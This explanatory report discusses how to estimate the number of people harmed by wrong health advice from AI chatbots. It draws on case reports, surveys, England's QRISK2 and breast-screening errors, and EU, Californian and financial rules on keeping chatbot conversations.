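# Estimating how many people were harmed by wrong AI advice when the records are incomplete

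## What is being estimated and why it goes unobserved

Advisory AI is any AI system whose output is advice that a person may follow or ignore. The most familiar kind is the general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people ask about symptoms, medicines, money and law. Some people act on wrong answers and suffer harm they would otherwise have avoided. Regulators, courts and AI companies may want to know how many, but they can rarely count them because usually nobody recorded the whole sequence, from the question to the harm. They can instead estimate the number from partial evidence, such as surviving conversations, surveys, reports of harm, and hospital and death statistics. Many of the methods come from older fields that face the same problem, such as the study of side effects of medicines and faults in medical devices. Health advice is the main example here because a wrong answer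 can injure someone directly.

### Four steps from advice to harm

1. A person asks for advice and receives it. Each such occasion is an exposure.
2. The advice is wrong by some stated standard. The share of exposures in which this happens is the error rate.
3. The person acts on the advice. The share of people given a piece of advice who act on it is the reliance rate. Someone who received wrong advice and acted on it is an affected person, whether or not harm followed.
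4. Harm follows that would not have occurred without the wrong advice. This is excess harm.

A person can act on advice by doing nothing. Someone with chest pain who reads that it is probably indigestion and stays home has acted on the advice just as much as someone who takes a pill because of it.

Each step produces its own count. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1,000 people ask a chatbot 3,000 health questions in a month and 150 of the answers are wrong. Some people get more than one wrong answer, so perhaps 120 people are misled, meaning that they receive at least one. If 30 of them act on what they read, those 30 are affected. Ten of the 30 then fall ill, but six would have fallen ill anyway, which leaves four people with excess harm. A journalist could truthfully report any of these five numbers for the same month, depending on what is being counted.

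The four are also the hardest people to identify, because usually nobody can tell which of the ten patients would otherwise have stayed well. Excess harm therefore often shows up only as a difference between groups. It is a gross figure, so it doesn't subtract the people whom good advice helped. There are anecdotes of good advice too, including one in which ChatGPT told a man with a dangerous breakdown of muscle tissue to go to the emergency department.

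### How many people ask

Good figures exist only for how often people ask AI for advice. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported in January 2026 that healthcare made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide, or billions of messages a week. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare in a given week, and more than 40 million people did so on a given day. The number of people asking each week rose from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, to more than 300 million by July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

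The January figures are consistent once their units are clear. Forty million people a day is 280 million person-days a week. These are spread over 200 million people or somewhat more, so the average health user asks on one or two days a week and sends several messages each time.

Reports of these figures can easily get the units wrong, though. Madhyamam Online's *Over 40 million users have asked ChatGPT healthcare questions* reported 40 million people a day as 40 million users who "have asked". Wang (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper article *OpenAI推ChatGPT健康功能 全美用戶開放*, reported 300 million people a week as 300 million queries a week. The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026) states that "hundreds of millions" of people consult ChatGPT about their health daily, which looks like the weekly figure with the wrong unit.

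Those errors all concern how many people ask. A more serious error is to treat a count from one step as a count from another. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, put 222 questions to four chatbots in late 2024 and had physicians judge the answers. Depending on the chatbot, between 5% and 13% of answers were unsafe, meaning that some part could harm a patient who acted on it. The paper suggests that "millions of patients could be receiving unsafe medical advice". It also cites an estimate that 43 million Americans ask chatbots medical questions at least monthly, and 5% to 13% of 43 million is 2.2 to 5.6 million. The claim is therefore reasonable if each person asks one question a month and real questions resemble the test questions, though the models tested have long been superseded. But it counts people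 who received unsafe advice, so quoting it as a number of people harmed assumes that all of them acted on the advice and were hurt by it.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so 15% is about 40 million people. Of these uses, a wrong answer about whether to see a doctor can most easily keep a sick person at home. The detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey, show 50% for symptoms and 29% for the decision about a doctor, because those percentages are shares of the 1,919 respondents who use chatbots at all.

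Other polls cover different periods. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, reported in March that 32% of adults had turned to chatbots for health information in the past year. By June, Good Morning America's *Americans increasingly using AI bots* (2026) was citing a newer KFF figure of 29% for use at least monthly. None of these percentages measures whether the answers were right.

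### The man who ate bromide

One well-documented case shows how little of the sequence can survive in the records. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He reported taking no medicines or supplements. A blood test showed an unusually high chloride level, and after consulting poison control, the doctors suspected bromism, a form of poisoning by bromide salts that was common in the early twentieth century and is now rare. Bromide causes falsely high readings on the standard chloride test. Within a day the man was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

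As he improved, he explained that he had read about the ill effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and had decided to cut chloride out of his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

The doctors had no access to the man's conversation log and wrote that they could never know with certainty what answer he had received. They inferred from the timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This shows that the system could produce such an answer, but not what it produced for this man after whatever he had typed before.

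| Step | What exists in the bromide case | Recorded at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| He asked | His own account, given while recovering | Not in anything the doctors saw |
| The answer was wrong | The doctors' later test with a similar question | Not in anything the doctors saw |
| He acted on it | His own account, supported by the bromide in his blood | In part |
| Excess harm followed | Hospital records of the poisoning | The poisoning, yes; its dependence on the advice, no |

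It is unclear whether the answer was wrong. According to the case report, the patient had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". If the chatbot was discussing cleaning, its statement may have been accurate and the mistake may have been his. Bromide certainly poisoned him, but the excess harm is also uncertain, because he had already resolved to eliminate chloride and might have found bromide through an ordinary web search.

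Retellings have tended to fill in these gaps. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, keeps the word "reportedly" in the title of its entry, *ChatGPT Reportedly Suggests Sodium Bromide as Chloride Substitute*, but the press coverage listed there includes the headline "Man Follows Diet Advice From ChatGPT, Ends Up With Psychosis". The entry also counts the man's vitamin deficiencies as part of the harm, whereas the case report mentions them alongside his extremely restrictive vegetarian diet.

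In the Winters lawsuit, by contrast, the user survived and the conversation was preserved. The complaint, which quotes the messages, alleges that ChatGPT told Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, to stay in a recliner and limit his movement despite dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, that he did so, and that in July 2025 blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. FindLaw recounts that one of his doctors allegedly blamed the immobility. OpenAI's position, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, is that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. A court may reject the allegations, but both sides can refer to the messages when they argue about all four steps. The messages still cannot establish what Winters would have done if he had never asked.

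### Why serious cases can be the hardest to see

The bromide case came to light by luck. The poison distorted a routine blood test, someone thought of a nearly forgotten diagnosis, and the patient recovered enough to explain what he had done and chose to mention the chatbot. If he had instead stopped taking blood pressure tablets on bad advice and suffered a stroke, the hospital would have recorded only the stroke.

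Some of the people who could best describe what happened are dead. In the case covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, the dead user's family brings the claim. (OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the interactions took place on a version no longer available.) Death attracts attention, so severity can also help a case surface. But a family has to suspect the chatbot before looking for evidence in the chats, and Draelos and colleagues think it unlikely that a catastrophe will lead to "anyone digging through the chatbot history" of the patient.

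Survivors may not know that AI advice harmed them. Only 5% of the chatbot health users whom Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed called the information not too helpful or not at all helpful. That could mean the answers are mostly good, or that people cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible wrong one. The person harmed may also never have used a chatbot. OpenAI estimated that Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week in October 2026 about healthcare for someone else, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*. A child or an elderly parent given care based on such advice cannot report where it came from.

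In KFF's survey, 58% of those who used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who used it for mental health saw a mental health professional. The rest had no such visit where someone could have noted their use of AI. Patients who do go are asked about medicines, supplements and allergies, but if the form doesn't mention AI, the clinician has no prompt to ask about it. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, points out that the UK and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents involving medicines and medical devices, but that no comparable requirement covered chatbots when he wrote in April 2026.

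### Estimates, intervals and missing records

An estimate is a calculated guess at a number that nobody has counted in full. KFF did not ask every American adult; it asked 1,343 of them, a figure given in SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, and its 32% is an estimate of the share among all adults. A different 1,343 people would have given a slightly different answer, so a careful estimate comes with an interval, a range of values around it. For a simple random sample the usual 95% interval extends on each side by about

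1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share found and n the number of people asked. For KFF's poll that works out at 2.5 percentage points, giving a range of 29.5% to 34.5% (weighting the sample, as real polls do, usually widens this a little). The 95% describes the method. If a pollster repeated the survey many times and calculated a fresh interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. Statisticians call that success rate the interval's coverage.

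The formula accounts only for chance differences in who gets sampled. In June 2025 a smaller poll of 490 adults, Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools*, found that 52% had used an AI tool for health information in the past year, with a margin of 5.4 points. Its interval runs from about 47% to 57%, far from KFF's. The eight months between the polls make the gap harder to explain, since chatbot use has been growing and the later poll found less of it. The likelier causes are the wording of the question and the kind of people who answer each pollster. If both polls are meant to measure the same thing, at least one of them has a bias, an error that consistently pushes the result in one direction. Surveying more people would narrow that poll's interval without correcting the bias.

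Sometimes the evidence supports only a lower bound on the number of people harmed. If a list of confirmed cases includes 38 different people, at least 38 people were harmed.

Reiter describes a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched psychiatric notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 and found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, for instance by consolidating delusions. He adds that these cases involved less than 0.1% of the service's patients, and regards such data as probably the best way to get a representative picture. The figure is valuable as a count of what clinicians wrote down, but using it as a rate of harm assumes that no harm occurred where none was recorded. A patient whose notes don't mention chatbots may never have used one, or may never have been asked. The notes would look the same whether clinicians recorded one harmful case in ten, which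 would make the true number 380, or one in a hundred, which would make it 3,800. Even using 38 as a lower bound assumes that the clinicians and researchers judged the cause correctly, because a delusion that would have consolidated without the chatbot is not excess harm.

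## Deciding who received wrong advice: two past software errors

Counting the people who received wrong advice requires deciding what "wrong" means and finding out what each person should have been told. Epidemiologists use the term "case definition" for the rule that determines who is counted. Two English incidents, neither involving a chatbot, show how much a total can change when the rule changes. In 2016 a faulty calculator was found to have been giving GPs (family doctors) wrong estimates of their patients' risk of heart disease. In 2018 the government announced that hundreds of thousands of women had missed an invitation to breast screening. Officials called everyone who had received a wrong score or missed an invitation "affected", whether or not the error changed what anyone did.

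### The heart-risk calculator

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Doctors use the result to decide on treatment. Since 2014 English guidance has recommended offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people whose risk is above 10% if lifestyle changes don't help. Before that the threshold was 20%. The software company TPP had built the calculator into SystmOne, its GP records system.

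GP records store diagnoses as codes. QRISK2 used one set of codes and SystmOne another, so TPP had to map each code to its equivalent. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reported that the mapping contained errors and that some codes were missing. If the code for a patient's rheumatoid arthritis had no match, for example, the formula would treat the patient as not having the disease and give a risk score that was too low. Other patients got scores that were too high, according to the regulator, MHRA (2016).

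The fault arose only when the calculator's form was filled in automatically from the patient's record. In *QRISK2 review process*, Geddes (2016) explained to GPs on behalf of the health service that a doctor who cleared the form and typed in the details got an unaffected score. A list of everyone scored in SystmOne would therefore have included people whose scores were right.

Once TPP had corrected the mapping, it could rerun the calculator on the stored records and compare the new scores with the old ones, without relying on the memory of patients or doctors. The GP magazine Pulse reported that the first lists had around 20 patients per partner (a GP who co-owns the practice) and went back only to October 2015. Digital Health later reported a total of 260,000 to 270,000 patients going back as far as 2009, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. It is hard to tell how much the lists had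 grown, because the first figure is per partner, and a practice with five partners would have started with about 100 patients.

It is also unclear what the larger figure counts. Geddes told practices to expect to review up to about 100 patients each, and described four groups to check. For most people in these groups, the old and new scores were on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. One group was patients not taking statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%. That suggests the larger figure leaves out many people whose score was wrong by too little to matter. But TPP said the error had pushed only a "handful" of patients across a threshold.

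These statements could both be true if many patients had crossed a threshold for reasons other than the error. The new scores used each patient's latest data, not the data from the day of the original score. A patient correctly scored at 9% in 2011 might score 12% in 2016 just from being five years older, and so appear on the list. Another might have scored 8% in 2015 when the correct score was 11%, then quit smoking and lowered the correct score to 8%. That patient would not appear on the list, despite having received a wrong score. For patients already on statins, recalculation could not recover the correct score, because the drug had lowered the cholesterol reading used in the formula. Geddes advised doctors to tell these patients that nobody knew what their untreated score would be.

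These were sensible choices for deciding who needed treatment in 2016. Counting the people who had received wrong advice would have required running the corrected formula on the data as they stood on the day of each score, then applying the threshold in force that day. In 2012, a score of 8% instead of 12% would not have changed whether the guidance recommended a statin, because both were below the 20% threshold.

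No one appears to have published a count of changed treatments or of harm. Geddes promised an audit in a sample of practices, but it was to measure the extra work for GPs. The MHRA called the overall risk to patients low, based on clinical advice. Grant Ingrams, a GP representative, told Pulse that a patient whose high risk went unnoticed might have had a stroke, and a patient with a low risk might have had side effects from a statin. Practices could probably have counted changed prescriptions, since GP records include them. Excess harm would have been harder to count, because some people have heart attacks even when they take the right drugs.

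### The missed invitations to breast screening

England's breast-screening programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for an X-ray every three years. On 2 May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, told Parliament that a "computer algorithm failure" had left an estimated 450,000 women without their final invitation since 2009. He said that 309,000 of them were thought to be alive and that between 135 and 270 may have had their lives shortened (House of Commons, *Breast Cancer Screening*, 2018). The inquiry he ordered, the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), concluded in December that there had been no large-scale algorithm failure.

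The confusion began over whether screening up to 70 stopped at a woman's 70th birthday or on the day before her 71st. The reviewers could find no early document that settled this. Screening units invite women in batches, usually one GP practice at a time, and select them by year of birth. Depending on when her practice's turn comes, a woman gets her first invitation in the year she turns 50, 51 or 52, and her seventh and last in the year she turns 68, 69 or 70.

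In November 2013 a new service specification required screening units to invite women every 36 months "until they reach the age of 71". Suppose a woman received her seventh invitation at 67, in the year she turned 68. Under the long-standing practice that was her last, but under the specification she was due an eighth three years later, when she was still 70. The reviewers believe the specification's wording was a mistake. Nobody changed the software to match it, and units went on telling women that routine screening ended at 70.

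Public Health England, which oversaw the programme, noticed the mismatch while checking data related to AgeX, a trial of screening for women slightly outside the usual ages. The trial's software treated women in the year they turned 71 as part of its older group, and it randomly left that group out of some batches. Some of these women were still 70, so under the specification the software appeared to be dropping women who were entitled to an invitation. The trial team told the agency that the software matched the way the programme had been set up. The agency still used the specification as its standard, on internal legal advice, and applied it to women who had been due for screening as far back as 2009.

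The figure of 450,000 came from comparing expected with actual invitations. Hawkes, in *Breast cancer screening error*, reported that units should have invited 350,000 women a year but had fallen short by an average of 50,000 a year for nine years. According to the reviewers, Hunt chose the highest possible figure, which included women who had moved or died, so as not to miss anyone. In March, the agency had given ministers an estimate of about 206,000, based on data from roughly 30% of screening centres.

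| Women | When | Whom the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 450,000 | May 2018 | The most who could have missed a final invitation since 2009 |
| 174,000 | June 2018 | The upper estimate from fuller data, with up to 130,000 still alive |
| 196,000 | By June 2018 | Women who were sent a letter about it |
| 122,000 | By September 2018 | Those left after removing 74,000 who got the letter by mistake |
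| 67,000 | December 2018 | Those left after also removing about 55,000 who were due before the specification existed |
| 5,000 | December 2018 | Those who should have had another invitation even under the older practice |

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of health screening* (2019) presents 450,000, 174,000 and 122,000 as successive revisions, but the figures cover different groups. The two larger figures include women who had died, whereas the 122,000 comes from a list of women the agency wrote to. Among living women, the sequence is 309,000, then 130,000, then 122,000. Most of the apparent fall from 174,000 to 122,000 therefore seems to come from leaving out the dead. The 5,000 comes from the same list, so it also excludes women who had died. Excluding them makes sense when the purpose is to offer scans, but a count of shortened lives has to include them.

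The review also did not settle which definition to use. The reviewers wrote that there had been no incident if the specification had neither changed policy nor given women a legitimate expectation of another scan. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Independent Breast Screening Review recommendations* (2019) kept the age limit at 70 years and 364 days, and moved the start of the incident to April 2014, when the specification was due to take effect. That definition would probably give a total much closer to 67,000 than to 5,000. In the House of Commons' *Breast Cancer Screening Programme* (2018), an MP had already quoted 67,000 as the number of women not invited.

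### From missed invitations to shortened lives

The estimate of 135 to 270 shortened lives came from a statistical model, not from patients' records. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, reached a similar answer with arithmetic that Hawkes reproduces. The screening programme claimed that each round of screening prevents one early death per 1,400 women, and about 70% of the women would have attended if invited:

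450,000 × 0.70 ÷ 1,400 = 225

The 70% works like a reliance rate, because a missing invitation makes no difference to a woman who would have ignored it. The total comes from multiplying partial rates, so any error in the first number carries through to the last. The same calculation gives 87 shortened lives for 174,000 women, 34 for 67,000, and two or three for 5,000. The official estimates also fell with the count. Hunt (2018) told Parliament in June that the number was fewer than 75, and by December it was zero to 34, according to Hansard's *Independent Breast Screening Review* (2018).

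The one in 1,400 was also a weak number, and correcting the count could not fix it. An epidemiologist told Hawkes that there was no evidence on the effect of missing a single scan after 20 years of screening. Hunt had mentioned the lack of clinical consensus about screening at this age, and said that the true figure might be considerably lower. But the BBC's *Breast screening error 'shortened up to 270 lives'* began by reporting that up to 270 women "may have died". Writing for the charity Cancer Research UK, Hiom (2018) complained in *Breast screening error* that people were already repeating the estimate as a fact about lives lost.

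The estimate was also a gross figure, which did not subtract the harm avoided by women who were not invited. Screening finds some slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and women then have treatment they did not need. Spiegelhalter calculated that if 270 women had lost years of life, up to 800 might have avoided unnecessary treatment because they were not invited. A net figure would require deciding how many unnecessary operations equal one early death, and the answer is not obvious.

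### What the announcement cost

The helpline took more than 8,000 calls on its first day and over 46,000 in the first month or so. Screening units learned of the incident on the same day as the public, and the health service added 68,000 appointments in four weeks. The reviewers thought that about two in three of the women who got letters (129,000 of 196,000) were wrongly told that they might have missed a final screening. Some of those who accepted a catch-up scan will have risked needless treatment.

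The distress is harder to measure. In a survey for the review, 18% of respondents recalled feeling worried or anxious when they realised they had not had an invitation, and 20% had not been concerned. A quarter felt relieved or reassured by the letter, but some women who already had breast cancer found it upsetting. Only 2,496 women responded, about 2% of those approached, and they may not be typical. The survey also went only to the 122,000 still on the list, so it missed the 74,000 who had received the letter by mistake.

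Public Health England began looking for harm case by case. By March 2019 it had provisionally identified the women with cancer who needed further investigation, and it planned to offer each a meeting with her doctor about whether the missed scan could have affected her prognosis. Hiom had warned that even this can be difficult to answer for an individual.

### Trying the same thing with a chatbot

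For a given set of patient details, the corrected QRISK2 returns one number, and any other number is wrong. The screening programme had a written age rule, but the count could still be 5,000 women or 122,000, depending on how one ambiguous phrase was read. A chatbot has no fixed correct output to compare its answers with. If someone mentions a headache, the chatbot might suggest rest, and seeing a doctor if it persists. That may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone who also has a stiff neck and a fever and didn't think to mention them. Whether the advice counts as wrong depends on whether the chatbot should have asked about other symptoms. An investigator has to settle questions like this for every kind of answer in the study, and a panel of doctors may disagree about them.

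TPP could recalculate scores because the patients' details were still in their medical records, but a chatbot company may have deleted the conversation. If the full conversation survives, reviewers can judge the answer directly, but they won't see diagnoses or test results the user left out. If the log is missing, reviewers can ask the question again, as the doctors in the bromide case did. This is unreliable because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time and the company may have retired the version involved.

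The health service also knew who its patients were and how to reach them. It could use NHS numbers to trace people who had left a SystmOne practice, and Public Health England contacted 195,565 women in England within 16 days of Hunt's announcement. A chatbot company may have an email address for each account holder, but it may have no way to reach someone who used the service without an account, or the elderly parent someone was asking for. Even with everyone's address, a company that knew one in 100 of its answers about some drug had been wrong, but had not kept the conversations, would have to alarm about 99 people unnecessarily for each person it needed to warn.

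## Which chatbot records must be kept, and which are deleted

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's two main chatbot laws yet require a company to keep an adult's health conversation with a general chatbot. Whether the conversation is kept depends mostly on the company's policy and whether the user deletes it. New duties start in 2027 and 2028, but they will probably cover few such conversations. The broadest order to preserve chatbot conversations so far came from a judge in a copyright case.

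### What an EU log has to show

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may be dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider (the company that put the system on the market) monitor it after release, and the deployer (an organisation using it, such as a hospital) monitor how it is running.

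Two further articles set a minimum time for keeping logs. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Harm from advice to stop taking blood pressure tablets could take years to appear, so a regulator might expect some companies to keep logs for longer. But other laws, especially on data protection, take precedence over both articles, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it.

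Neither period helps much if the log leaves out the conversation, and Article 12 doesn't make clear whether it may. A log entry might give the time, the model version, the topic "medicines" and the fact that no safety filter reacted. That would record an exposure, but not whether the advice was wrong. Article 12 mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For those systems, the log must include the input that produced a match. A company could reasonably argue that lawmakers would have mentioned users' messages too if they had wanted them kept.

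A regulator could argue that Article 12 logs must include the chatbot's advice, because nobody can spot dangerous advice without reading it. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide, *Record-keeping*, gives this argument some support, since it lists finding the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour as one use of a log. Until a court or a binding standard settles the question, an investigator shouldn't assume that an Article 12 log contains any advice.

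### Whether the EU rules cover a chatbot that gives health advice

No one has to follow these logging rules yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems intended for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by certain product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Chatbot companies often replace their models several times a year, so the exemption may not protect them for long, though they could dispute whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

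A chatbot can be high-risk because it is a medical device. EU law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that an outside body must assess nearly all such devices. That requirement makes the AI in them high-risk. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, which helps the company argue that ChatGPT is not a medical device.

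The other way is through Annex III, which lists the triage of emergency patients (deciding who needs help first) but not ordinary health advice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service as high-risk, but not a system that schedules medical appointments. Asking ChatGPT at home whether chest pain needs an ambulance falls somewhere between the two, because the chatbot is sorting urgent cases from minor ones, but not for an emergency service.

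A general chatbot might still be high-risk because of its other uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents a system as useful for almost anything, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the company's marketing promotes it. Annex III lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, so a chatbot could become high-risk because its maker never excluded that use. The logging duty applies to the whole system, so it would then presumably cover conversations about chest pain too.

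The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. But *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, calls them the best available guide to how authorities will apply the law. Under the current wording, giving health advice probably doesn't by itself make a general chatbot high-risk, but a company that advertises its chatbot for every use risks having it classified that way.

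The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to keep data needed to check its compliance with the Act. The office supervises many chatbots built by the same company as their underlying model. An order could save conversations that a company would otherwise delete, but it would have to relate to a duty in the Act, and the office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. A researcher who wanted to count people harmed by wrong dosage advice would have no right to the data.

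### What California counts and what it preserves

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed that October, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A general chatbot may meet this definition. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

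From 1 July 2027, the operators of these chatbots must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention once a year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and what protocols they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office will publish data from them.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Ten thousand referrals could mean 10,000 people, or 1,000 people who each saw the message ten times. A rise could mean more users, more distress or a more sensitive detector. The figure also excludes cases where the safeguard failed, such as when someone describes a plan to die and the chatbot keeps discussing it without making a referral.

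An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful figures. According to a California Legislature analysis, operators would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second figure would have been the closest thing in the bill to a count of bad answers, although a chatbot can also have a good reason to bring up suicide, such as asking a distressed user about it directly. The final law includes neither figure, and it also omits the regular outside audits described in the California State Assembly analysis.

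California's SB 1119, approved on 10 September 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots open to users under 18 to keep certain conversations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must keep any conversation indicating serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in a usable, exportable form, and can't delete the child's account during that time. The duty starts on 1 July 2027, but it applies only once the operator has given notice of a credible and imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

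There are several gaps here for anyone trying to count cases:

- When an operator detects an imminent threat, it can either notify a parent or connect the child to a crisis helpline. The duty to preserve refers to having "provided notice", so an operator that offers only the helpline may not have to save the conversation.
- An operator can preserve only what it still has. If parents discover the chats two months after their child deleted them, the operator may have nothing left to save.
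- A teenager who takes a dangerous dose because a chatbot misread a label falls outside the rule, unless the conversation also suggested a risk of self-harm.

Even with these gaps closed, the records collected under the law would include only conversations that had already raised an alarm. Investigators could learn a lot from them about individual cases but very little about how often chatbots give bad advice, because the ordinary conversations would be missing.

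New York's S9051B instead restricts the product. The law firm Fox Rothschild reported that both houses had passed the bill, and that it would stop AI companions from flattering minors or suggesting to them that the AI is human. It still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval when Bloomberg Government published *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The main sections of the version introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), cover the prohibition, its enforcement and further rulemaking. The ban might prevent some harm, but it would not by itself preserve conversations for investigators.

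Under general privacy laws, however, Californians can ask many companies to delete their personal information, and people in the EU have a similar right, with exceptions. The same laws let users request a copy of their data, and SB 1119 protects a parent's ability to request a child's data. For a single case, such a request may be the quickest way to get the conversation.

### Stockbrokers have to keep their messages

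Finance has had much stricter rules for decades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep the messages they send and receive about their business for at least three years, and to keep them easy to retrieve for the first two. The rule covers routine messages as well as those that lead to a complaint. Firms must also keep records of orders and trades.

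Brokerage firms must archive their business messages, so if a broker gives a client bad advice, an investigator can read the message, check whether the client bought the shares and see what happened to the price. The records mainly lack evidence of what the client would have done without the advice. Regulators have fined firms more than $2 billion in total after staff discussed business on WhatsApp and other channels that the firms weren't archiving.

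In 2024 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded its members that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A brokerage that runs its own chatbot for clients should therefore expect to archive the conversations. A client who asks ChatGPT about shares gets no such record. Extending the brokers' rule to health chatbots would be a big step, because people tell chatbots about miscarriages, addictions and affairs, while a brokerage's clients know they are dealing with a regulated firm about money.

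### What chatbot companies keep

For ordinary accounts, the often-cited 30-day limit on keeping chatbot conversations usually starts when the user presses delete. Under OpenAI's policy in late 2025, a normal ChatGPT conversation stayed in the user's account until the user deleted it. OpenAI then removed it from its systems within 30 days, unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it. OpenAI also deleted temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, within 30 days.

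Businesses can build products on OpenAI's models through its API, which lets their software connect to OpenAI's. OpenAI normally kept logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers could get a zero-retention contract, under which OpenAI did not store messages after answering them. The customer may still have its own copy, so someone investigating a hospital's chatbot should also ask the hospital for its records.

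The other main providers had different rules in late 2025. Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if users let it train on them and for 30 days if they didn't. It could keep messages for up to two years if they were flagged as breaking its rules. Google's Gemini deleted conversations after 18 months by default, and users could change this to three months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. If human reviewers had seen a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user had deleted the original.

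Retention policies change often, so an investigator needs the version in force on the day of the conversation. Because of these policies, the surviving logs are also not a random sample. Someone embarrassed about a symptom may well choose a temporary chat, and conversations that a filter flagged can be kept longer than those it missed.

### The New York Times case

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and other publishers brought similar cases. The news organisations wanted to know how often ChatGPT gave ordinary users text from their articles. The evidence was in users' conversations, which some users were deleting, so the news organisations had much the same problem as someone counting wrong medical answers.

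On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. One concern was that people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI called that speculation and objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June.

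The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, along with ordinary API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero-retention contracts. Some of the organisations most likely to use a chatbot for medical work, such as hospitals, were probably exempt.

OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI resumed its usual deletions, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue saving conversations from accounts that the news organisations had flagged.

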